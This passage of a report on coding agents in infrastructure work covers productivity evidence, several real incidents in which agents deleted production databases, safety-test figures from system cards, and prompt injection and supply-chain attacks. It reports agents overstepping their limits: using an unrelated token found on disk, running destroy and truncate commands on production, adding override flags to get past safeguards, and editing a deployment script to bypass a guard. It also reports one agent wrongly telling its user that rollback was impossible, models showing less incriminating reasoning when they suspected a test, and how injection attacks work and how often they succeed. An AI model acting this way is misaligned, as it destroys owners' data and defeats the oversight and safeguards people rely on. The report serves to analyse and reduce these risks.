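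Starting more work can also make every change slower. Confident Commit explains this with Little's Law, a rule that applies to any steady queue:

```
average time to finish a change = changes in progress ÷ changes finished per week
```

If a team has 20 changes in progress and finishes 10 a week, each change takes two weeks on average. If agents let the team work on 40 at once and it still finishes 10 a week, it looks twice as busy, but each change takes an average of four weeks.

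Testing and deployment can limit a team in the same way. When tests on the main branch fail, everyone waiting to release from it may be held up until someone finds the cause, and failures become more likely as the number of changes grows. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify responded to its higher volume by changing its testing, monitoring and ability to roll changes back. A count of merged changes leaves out the time and money these improvements take.

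### What people report

Surveys can cover work that isn't recorded in a repository, but they depend on people's ability to judge what would have happened without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. It asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become to them, their team or their managers (value).

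The median reported gain in speed was threefold. METR asked about value in three ways and got medians between 1.4-fold and twofold. A gap makes sense because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, which is a large gain in speed but adds little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

On one version of the value question, respondents estimated the gain at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027. The direction is plausible, but the estimates may be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public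 work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

Surveys by Atlassian, which sells the project-tracking tool Jira, show how much such answers can change in a year. In Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* (2025), a survey of 3,500 developers and managers, 68% of developers said AI saved them more than ten hours a week. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share was 26% a year later, and that only 28% found their work noticeably smoother than before AI.

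AI models improved a lot over that year, so worse tools probably don't explain the drop. Developers may have started to subtract the time they spend correcting AI's mistakes, or they may now compare their work with last year's AI-assisted work instead of with work done without AI. The two groups of respondents may also have differed. Harris (2026), in *Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes*, takes the survey as a sign that companies also need to address problems in the rest of their workflow. This is consistent with the data on releases, but it also suits the commercial interests of Atlassian, whose products organise that part of the workflow.

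### What carries over to infrastructure

No known controlled study isolates the effect of giving coding agents access to a cloud account. The experiments in earlier sections measured how often models succeeded, not how much time engineers saved. The evidence on time saved consists of surveys, interviews and companies' accounts of their own work.

In Pulumi's survey, the most common use of AI in infrastructure work was code review (70%), followed by security scanning (56%), cost optimisation (52%) and incident response (47%). Only 29% used AI to write infrastructure code. An agent can be useful for most of these tasks with read access or no access. Much of the current benefit may therefore not depend on letting agents change anything.

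The survey measures use and opinion, and some of its answers are hard to reconcile. Pulumi reports that 72% of respondents agreed that proactive AI monitoring had reduced their number of incidents, although only 64% used AI for monitoring. It also describes the same figure, 45%, both as the share of respondents whose agents do at least half of their infrastructure work and as the share whose agents generate at least half of their infrastructure code. These are very different claims, since someone can have an agent write most of the code and still spend most of the week on reviews and outages. Pulumi sells an infrastructure agent, so it has a reason to prefer the broader claim about work.

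In Pulumi's survey, 7% of respondents chose slow provisioning as their biggest technical challenge and 12% chose debugging failed applies. A closed loop helps most directly with these two problems. More respondents chose consistency between environments, cost, or security. Manual reviews or approval gates, where a person must approve a change before it goes ahead, were part of the work for 61%. If agents write more changes and the same people approve them, the approval queue will grow as it did in ordinary programming.

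Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, looked at how organisations in many industries run agents. They interviewed 20 teams, surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on 86 systems that were in production or on trial. Increased productivity was a reason for building the agent in 80% of cases. Interviewed teams commonly measured productivity by comparing how long the agent and the alternative took to finish a job, and some reported that agents were ten times as fast as people.

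One of the 20 teams used an agent for infrastructure maintenance, and another used one to help engineers triage incidents, but the tenfold figure isn't specific to either. Pan and colleagues also found that 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, because their builders preferred control to capability. Most of the reported gains therefore came from agents that ran for only a few steps at a time, and they don't show what an agent can save when it works through a 40-step migration alone. The study ended in November 2025, and organisations may allow more steps now that agents' time horizons are longer.

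The foreword to DORA's 2025 report recounts a pilot of AI tools at Adidas, which is the closest thing to a comparison of fast and slow feedback. Teams that could get feedback quickly and work independently of other systems gained 20% to 30% in commits, pull requests and the speed of delivering features. Teams that depended on the company's central business-management software, and so waited longer for feedback, gained little or nothing. This fits the argument for closed loops, but nobody assigned teams to fast or slow systems at random, and feedback here meant how soon a team could test and release its work, whether or not an agent ran the tests.

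Many infrastructure teams resemble the slower group at Adidas. Their deployments take minutes or hours, and their systems are tightly coupled to those of other teams, which a sandbox account can't fully reproduce. The weak results in older repositories at He and colleagues' company also suggest that agents may help less in such settings, although those repositories also used older technology.

Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live systems, has published unusually detailed figures on how making more changes affected its own operations. According to its *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, merges to its main repository on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. The average day had about half as many. The sharpest rise followed the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when the same engineers began to delegate whole tasks instead of supervising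 each step. Sessions per user more than tripled between January and March.

Incidents also rose, from an average of 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. The second-quarter figure is 2.9 times the 2024 average, while the number of changes was about 2.5 times its old level. Across both quarters, incidents grew about as fast as changes, so each change was roughly as risky as before. Honeycomb has had no catastrophic failure caused by AI, and credits safeguards that limit the damage from any one change. But incidents more than doubled, and the extra work strained the teams that handled them.

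Honeycomb acknowledges that it also hired engineers, moved people to newer projects and invested in its internal tools during the same period. Some AI-written changes replaced ones that people would have written anyway, and Honeycomb has no controlled experiment to separate these from additional changes. The median engineer's output rose by about 45%, much less than the headline suggests. Honeycomb doesn't expect AI to speed up all engineering equally. It advises more careful review the closer a change comes to stored data, and a lot of infrastructure work comes close to it.

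Another reason for caution is that the revert rate, the usual measure of quality, fits infrastructure poorly. He et al. could treat an unchanged revert rate as mildly good news because reverting an application change usually undoes most of the harm, but reverting an edit that deleted a database doesn't restore its records. A team could have a low revert rate and still lose more from one mistake than it had saved in a year.

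A proper test would randomly assign infrastructure tasks to agents with different levels of access. One group could only edit files, another could also read from the cloud account, and a third could deploy in a sandbox account. Researchers would need to record the engineers' own time, including reviews, how long it took to get each change working in production, and the cloud bill and any incidents over the following months.

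Even a good trial would probably be too small to measure the worst outcomes. If an agent with production access destroyed a database once in every 10,000 tasks, a trial with 800 tasks, about as many as in METR's second trial, would have a 92% chance of recording no losses. The access would look safe, but a company that gave its agents 50,000 tasks a year could expect to lose about five databases.

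## How agents with broad access deleted production systems

The loss of a whole database is too rare to show up in a productivity trial, so the evidence comes from individual incidents. In the best documented ones, the data's owner or the company that hosted it has published an account.

### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. By the end of the evening, the agent had deleted the course platform's network, servers and database, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Grigorev gives a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata, 2026), and Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* adds some details.

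Grigorev already managed the course platform with Terraform. Claude recommended a separate Terraform project for the new site, but Grigorev added it to the existing one to save $5 to $10 a month. The evening then went like this:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform planned to create everything again. The plan listed about a hundred resources, where Grigorev expected five or six.
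2. Claude Code was running without permission prompts, so it started to apply the plan while Grigorev was still taking this in. Grigorev stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.
3. Grigorev told Claude to delete only the duplicates, to leave production alone and to show a list first. Claude began deleting them through the AWS command line.
4. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied an archive of the old Terraform folder to the new computer, so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources. Claude unpacked it into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
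5. Claude proposed to finish the job with `terraform destroy`, which it described as cleaner and simpler. Grigorev saw this and let it run.

Claude argued that Terraform had created the duplicates and should therefore remove them. A few minutes earlier, that would have been right:

| Moment | What the state file listed | What destroy would have deleted |
|---|---|---|
| On the new computer, before the apply | Nothing | Nothing |
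| After the interrupted apply | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| After Claude unpacked the archive | Production | Production |

Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS backed up the database every night. But Grigorev didn't know that AWS deletes a managed database's automatic backups along with the database. The configuration had probably also switched off Terraform's final snapshot, as in the earlier sandbox example.

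To open a technical ticket, Grigorev had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to the AWS bill. AWS's support staff found a snapshot that customers can't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Without the snapshot, the records of older courses would have been permanently lost.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, it was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume (a disk attached to a service) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the production database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026) that one request had deleted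 the database and its backups in nine seconds.

Nobody had given the agent a credential for this. According to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), which draws on Crane's post, it found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it also allowed every other action on Railway's API. The core of the agent's request was one line:

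```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The request identifies the volume only by a number, so neither a reader nor Railway could tell from it whether the volume belonged to staging or production.

Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on most points. Railway did offer narrower tokens, limited to one project or even one environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the sign-up steps didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced the broadest token. Railway also treated the same deletion differently depending on where it came from. A user who deleted a volume in the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a request to the API took effect at once. (Railway has since added the delay to the API.)

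The accounts differ on the backups. Crane reported that the request had deleted them. Abdelwahab writes that it made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters. Railway did recover the data, but PocketOS couldn't know at the time that it was recoverable. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage and about two days of working from a three-month-old backup. Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

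Critics argued that PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," as Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports. In practice, though, storing a token on a computer where an agent has a shell gives the agent that token.

### AWS Cost Explorer and Replit

The facts of the AWS incident are harder to establish because Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about them. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to the report, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the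 engineers who ran them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the incident affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

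Amazon disputes the cause and importance of the incident more than the sequence of events. It called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence", which concedes that they were involved. It hasn't explained why Kiro would delete an environment, what the original task was or how engineers restored the service. Employees also told the newspaper about another outage, which involved the tool Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said that this outage hadn't affected a customer-facing service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true only if an internal outage doesn't count as affecting AWS.

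Replit runs a platform on which people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing it and had declared a freeze, so nothing in production should have changed. Fortune reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function couldn't restore the data. This was wrong, and he recovered it manually.

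Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He explained that an agent working in development had deleted data from production. Replit began automatically separating the development and production databases only afterwards, so the freeze during Lemkin's test was probably just an instruction, with no technical lock to enforce it.

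### Cases since April 2026

Newer models have made similar mistakes. On 13 July 2026, four days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked GPT-5.6 Sol for sample data to use in local tests. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* reports that the agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up command, `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`, which empties the users table and every table that refers to it. The project's test database setting contained the live database's address, so the command deleted production data.

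Another case that month involved Claude Opus 5 and a website's live database on the hosting service Supabase. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, explains the mechanism. The developer had let the agent run commands and repair the schema, which is the structure of the database's tables. To work out what needed changing, the agent used a command from the database tool Prisma:

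```
prisma migrate diff --shadow-database-url [address of the live database]
```

Prisma's shadow database is a scratch copy, which Prisma wipes before replaying the project's past schema changes in it. The agent had given the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma wiped the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of changes. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two of the tables disappeared because they weren't in the old files. The session took about ten minutes. It was a personal project, and the developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources.

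Prisma's documentation warned against using the same address twice, but the command ran without a confirmation prompt. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's own blog, cites another case, in which a request to change one field ended with 87 tables deleted. That project's settings also pointed to production.

Agents have also deleted files on people's own computers. OpenAI investigated a handful of such reports about GPT-5.6, and Willison (2026) quotes its explanation. In the most common case, the user had turned off the sandbox and the automatic reviewer. The model then tried to set `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's files, to a temporary folder, but deleted the user's real home folder by mistake. OpenAI considers this extremely rare but thinks it shouldn't happen even without protection (The Decoder, *GPT-5.6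 is deleting user files when given full access*).

### What the incidents have in common

In this table, an asterisk marks details that come only from the agent's own explanation:

| Case | Obstacle | Wrong assumption | Access beyond the task | What made recovery possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Duplicates that were slow to delete | The state file listed only duplicates | All of production | A snapshot only AWS could see |
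| PocketOS | A credential mismatch | The volume served only staging* | The whole Railway account | Railway's own copies |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Not public | Not public | A role broader than expected | Not public |
| Replit | Queries that returned nothing* | Not known | The live database | Replit's rollback function |
| Lemos's database | None reported | The test address led to a test database | The live database | Not reported |
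| Supabase website | A schema that needed repair | The live database was disposable | The live database | Backups and other sources |

The only feature shared by every case in the table is that the agent could change or delete production when its task didn't require that. PocketOS fits well with the common story of an agent that pushes past an obstacle, but Lemos's case doesn't, because running the tests was ordinary.

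Almost all of the agents' wrong assumptions were about which environment a command would affect. The agents had to infer this from a variable, a file or an identifier, and they relied on misleading evidence or had none. In a closed loop, an agent normally discovers such a mistake when it reads the result of its command, but in these cases the deletion had already happened by then.

Backups failed when they depended on the system they were meant to protect. At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the request that deleted the database also cut off access to recent backups. Both recovered only because their hosting companies had kept copies that neither the customers nor the agents could reach, and that the customers hadn't known about.

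### Why written instructions did not stop the agents

Grigorev had told Claude not to touch production, Lemkin had declared a freeze, and PocketOS had given Cursor written safety rules. Such instructions change what an agent is likely to do, but the agent can still do anything its credentials allow, because the cloud provider checks nothing else.

An instruction also depends on the agent understanding the system correctly. Telling an agent to leave production alone won't protect a database it has mistaken for a duplicate, and Claude may have been trying to follow Grigorev's instruction when it ran the destroy command. The wording was also a problem at PocketOS, where the rule Cursor later quoted banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume through Railway's API is far more destructive, but it isn't a git command, and no team can list every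 dangerous command in advance.

Agents tend to treat gaps like this one as permission. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its assumption that an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it.

Another reason, according to Madden, is that database tools often print instructions for bypassing their own protections. For example, when older versions of Prisma blocked a command that would delete data, the error message included the flag that overrides the block, `--accept-data-loss`. An agent that treats this warning like any other error will add the flag and continue.

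Still, written instructions help. In OpenAI's tests of simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm in 18.8% of runs. When it had a written policy on which actions need the user's approval, the rate fell to 8.0%, and destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero. These are large improvements, but a company whose database is at stake needs to know how severe the harm could be as well as how often it will occur.

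### Why a "confession" is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. Much of the press coverage treated this answer as an explanation of the cause.

A language model has no private record of why it produced an earlier action. When someone asks, it writes a plausible answer from the text it has been given, which includes the rules, the commands and an angry question. Any model given the same transcript could list the same broken rules, so the list is easy to check but doesn't explain why the rules failed. The claim about guessing may be true, since it fits the command, but an agent that had never considered staging could have written the same sentence. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" is even harder to test.

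Agents can also be wrong about plain facts. Replit's agent misinformed Lemkin about the rollback, and he later told Fortune that it would have been better to challenge it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the PocketOS story because part of it comes from the chatbot.

The commands, their timestamps, the provider's logs and any reasoning the model wrote down before it acted are much better evidence. The written reasoning is imperfect too. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. An experiment would be better still. In a FreeBSD forum discussion of Crane's post, one reader suggested recreating the situation in a sandbox with fake production data. Researchers could run it many times, with and without each rule, and count the deletions. Nobody appears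 to have published such a test for any of these incidents.

An agent's report can still be useful. In the Supabase case, the agent stopped by itself and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. That early warning was valuable even if the agent's account of the cause is unreliable.

### Failures of AI or of access control

The people involved disagree about who or what is at fault. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Grigorev blames himself for delegating plan, apply and destroy to an agent, and told Rootly that Claude isn't at fault. Crane blames Railway more than Cursor. Madden calls these incidents "tool failures", because database tools have long offered commands that erase everything and left users to be careful.

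Most of these views suit the person or company that holds them. Amazon sells Kiro, and Madden's post advertises a new version of Prisma that lacks the dangerous commands. Grigorev's view is the exception, since accepting the blame brought him no obvious benefit.

If the same agents had held credentials that reached only a test environment, they could not have destroyed production in any of the six cases, whatever their reasoning. That is a strong argument for treating access as the problem.

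A competent engineer with the same broad access would probably have lost Lemos's database too, because anyone who ran those tests would have cleared it. But at PocketOS, few engineers who met a credential mismatch in staging would have searched unrelated files for another token and used it to delete a disk. Grigorev also believes that working by hand would have avoided the disaster in his case, because nobody who knows Terraform would unpack the production state file into the working folder and then run destroy. Abdelwahab similarly says of Railway's customers that people who type a command know why they are running it, while an agent works from an interpretation of the task that can drift.

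Amazon is therefore right that any tool could have caused such an outage, but some tools may still be more likely to cause one than others. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but it hasn't published figures. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes a similar dispute over outages of Amazon's website and app in March 2026. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. CNBC reported that someone had removed the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon maintains that only one of them involved AI, and that AI wasn't the cause. The documents show that somebody at Amazon initially suspected AI, but they don't establish whether that suspicion was correct.

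The safeguards Amazon introduced after the December outage, such as mandatory peer review for production access, don't show whether its explanation of the outage is right. The Decoder finds them hard to reconcile with that explanation, but a company would respond to an engineer's mistake in much the same way.

In most of these cases, the loss required both broad access and the agent's behaviour. The access had often existed for months without harm before the agent's behaviour led to a loss. A company can control access more reliably than behaviour. It can remove a permission and be certain that the agent no longer has it, whereas a better model or a stricter instruction only makes a bad action less likely.

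### How often it happens

Nobody knows how often agents destroy production systems. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but no one has counted the tasks that ended safely. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if the 188 cases came from a million tasks, or one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion.

The count of incidents is unreliable too. Companies have good reasons not to disclose a lost database, so collections of incidents depend on people who post about their losses and reporters who find them newsworthy. Some entries also contain errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which carries an AI-generated summary, lists real estate as an affected industry, although PocketOS serves car rental businesses. A fair comparison would also require knowing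 how often engineers with the same access accidentally delete production systems, and no such figure exists.

Developers' system cards offer some measurements, though of different things. OpenAI's card from September 2026 compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in Lemos's case:

| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by Codex's automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
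| Tried to get around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Took a destructive action in simulated office work, without the approval policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Took a seriously misaligned action in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI designed the first three tests to provoke bad behaviour and ran them without its usual safeguards, so the rates are much higher than they would be in normal use. The barriers in the second test were mostly low-stakes, but the scenario is close to what happened at PocketOS, and the newer model still looked for a way around the barrier in about one run in five.

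The test in the last row is the closest to everyday work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to Codex and had each model redo the final turn of each conversation. Another model simulated the tools, and an automatic monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. It flagged 73 tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra. Astra's rate is about one in 1,600, so a team that gave it 100 similar tasks a day could expect a flag roughly every 16 working days.

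Most of the flagged actions were probably not deletions, but some of OpenAI's examples resemble the incidents above. A user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed version of the code. A safeguard allowed production deployments only from the main version, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. In another task, the user asked it only to investigate duplicate notifications, but it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials, and the PocketOS deletion began with such a search.

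OpenAI warns that these results don't directly measure the risk outside the company. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and this may have made it behave better. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The improvement therefore looks real, though the absolute rates could differ in a company with messier permissions.

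In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, but described the absolute rates as low. The first reports of deleted files and databases appeared within days of the release. These reports are consistent with the card, because even a very low rate will produce some losses among a large number of users.

Anthropic has also reported improvements. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a failure rate of 0.8% on one test, down from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, according to hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. In a harder test, the testers used prefill, writing the opening of the model's response for it. Mythos Preview then acted destructively in 18–25% of cases and Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using, in 40–48%. An agent that has started on a bad course seems much more likely to continue. In its system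 card for the later Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found attempts to circumvent restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or single model responses. An agent may need hundreds of responses for one task, so the risk per task can be much higher than the risk per response. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each response carried the same independent risk, a task with 200 responses would have about a 2% chance of at least one attempt. None of these cards reports the number of destructive actions per thousand tasks in a real cloud account, which is the figure an infrastructure team would most want.

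## Hostile instructions and stolen credentials

In the incidents above, agents destroyed data by mistake. An attacker can use the same access to do damage on purpose, which gives organisations a second reason to restrict it. The attacker can plant instructions in something the agent reads, tamper with the agent's software, or steal the credentials it uses.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in material an agent reads, to get the agent to follow them. Infrastructure agents read a lot of material that outsiders can write. Anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public project, publish a package with its own documentation, or put up a web page. Visitors to a website even write part of its logs, because web servers usually record part of each request.

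Ordinary software can keep data apart from commands. For example, a program can send a database a query and a customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. A language model, by contrast, receives the user's request, the company's rules and the contents of a log file as one sequence of text. Developers mark where each part came from and train models to give the user's words priority, which makes a model likely, but not certain, to treat the log file as data rather than commands.

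An agent can't ignore every instruction it reads, because its feedback loop works by letting text affect what it does next. Documentation lists the commands that install a package, for example, and an error message may name the setting to change. An agent that reads a database tool's warning and adds the flag that overrides it is following instructions from the tool's output with no attacker involved, and prompt injection exploits the same behavior.

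### Three conditions for serious harm

An injected instruction can generally do serious harm only if the agent reads untrusted input, has access to something valuable, and can act on it or send data out. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", described a version of this for data theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The third condition is easier to meet in infrastructure work, because an agent can delete a database without sending data out.

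Some typical jobs meet all three conditions and others don't:

| What the agent does | Untrusted input | Valuable access | Way to act or send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds test networks in an empty sandbox account, with web access | Yes | Very little | Yes |
| Checks staff-written Terraform files, with no internet connection | Very little | Possibly, if the files contain secrets | No |
| Investigates outages with read-only access and a web browser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
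| Repairs production through a shell | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third agent's read-only access stops it from changing anything, but it could still leak confidential data. It may be able to read customers' records, or a Terraform state file with passwords in it, and a request to a web page can carry that data out.

An agent with no credentials can still cause harm later. If a planted instruction leads it to write a firewall rule that allows traffic from any address, the rule takes effect when somebody else applies the file. The company depends on a policy check or a reviewer to catch the rule.

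Infrastructure agents often meet all three conditions because each one makes them more useful. They read logs and documentation to diagnose problems, hold credentials to query the cloud, and use a shell to test repairs.

### How often injection works

Developers measure resistance to injection by planting hostile text in simulated tasks and counting how often the agent obeys it. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports results for a set of particularly strong attacks from Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, compared with 12.6% against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 12.5% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The success rate against Opus 4.5 rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred.

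If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and was weak against others. An attacker who finds a weak point can therefore expect it to work again.

The risk also depends on the type of task. For the *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), Anthropic tested the model with a program that adapts its attacks to the results. No attack succeeded in the coding tests, even without extra safeguards. But when the model operated a computer through its screen, single attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts worked in 78.6% of scenarios. Extra safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. An agent that edits Terraform and then clicks through a cloud provider's website does both kinds of work, so the coding score alone would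 understate its risk.

Leading models of late 2026 are newer than all of these and probably resist attacks better. A lower attack success rate is useful because it makes attacks harder and stops careless ones. But the rate is an average over the attacks the testers tried, and a real attacker can practise on the same public model and use only the attacks that work.

The number of attacks also matters. If one planted instruction in 10,000 succeeded, a company whose agents encountered 10,000 independent attacks would have a 63% chance of at least one succeeding. The risk from 10,000 ordinary runs is much lower because most runs contain no hostile text. But a single poisoned page of documentation can reach agents at thousands of companies.

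Even a measured attack success rate of zero leaves some risk. If none of 1,000 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The success rate also doesn't measure how much damage a successful attack can do, which depends on the agent's access.

### The tampering with Amazon Q Developer

On 13 July 2025, an attacker added a prompt to the code of Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. The prompt told the agent to delete system and cloud resources. Amazon unknowingly published the altered version on 17 July and released a clean one a week later. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports that the extension had nearly a million installs.

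The planted code ran when a user opened the extension. Mend.io's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) reports that a syntax error stopped the code from passing the prompt to the command-line version of Amazon Q as intended. AWS reported that no production services or users were affected, and the attacker's error was a major reason for that. Some agents might have refused the prompt anyway, but the incident provides no evidence of how many.

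In its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS traced the attack to an overly powerful GitHub token in the settings of the service that builds the extension, describing the token as "inappropriately scoped". The first version of the bulletin described only an attempted change, although the altered extension had been public for six days.

The attacker didn't need to steal any user's cloud credentials. If the planted code had worked, each agent would have acted with the access its user had given it. For a user with an empty test account, the worst outcome would have been minor, but an engineer with administrator access to a production environment could have lost everything in it.

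An attacker can also hide malware in a package and wait for an agent to install it, which works even if the agent never follows a hostile instruction. OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026) describes a code change, co-written by Claude Opus, that added a malicious package to a trading program and let thieves steal cryptocurrency. The description is AI-generated, so its details need checking. Agent software can also have ordinary security flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* announces fixes for two such flaws in Amazon Q plug-ins for four code editors, and offers no workaround for people who don't upgrade.

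### The Binance theft

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 did far more damage. Binance's *Security Incident Update* put the total impact at about $6.3 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, an accusation North Korea denies (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

Binance published its findings on 3 November. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives this sequence, in which A, B and C are three engineers:

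1. In June, A clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what A and A's colleagues did.
2. In September, B had a job interview with a company that didn't exist, and downloaded an "assignment" containing malware onto a work computer.
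3. On 20 October, the attackers used B's computer to reach an internal AI tool, which they used to take over the computers of A and C.
4. On A's computer, they found a token that allowed its holder to deploy containers (packaged programs) on Binance's systems.
5. On 29 October, they logged on to C's computer, used A's credentials to deploy a container, and ran a script that started the theft. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent them 233 million units of the currency XRP.

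Binance found no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The attackers didn't need the keys, because they could deploy and run a program inside the system that was allowed to sign transactions, which in effect let them move money.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element in the theft was the victim's AI tool, not any AI the attacker had. The theft also involved a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and Segal says "none of it required a model". Segal also calls this the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

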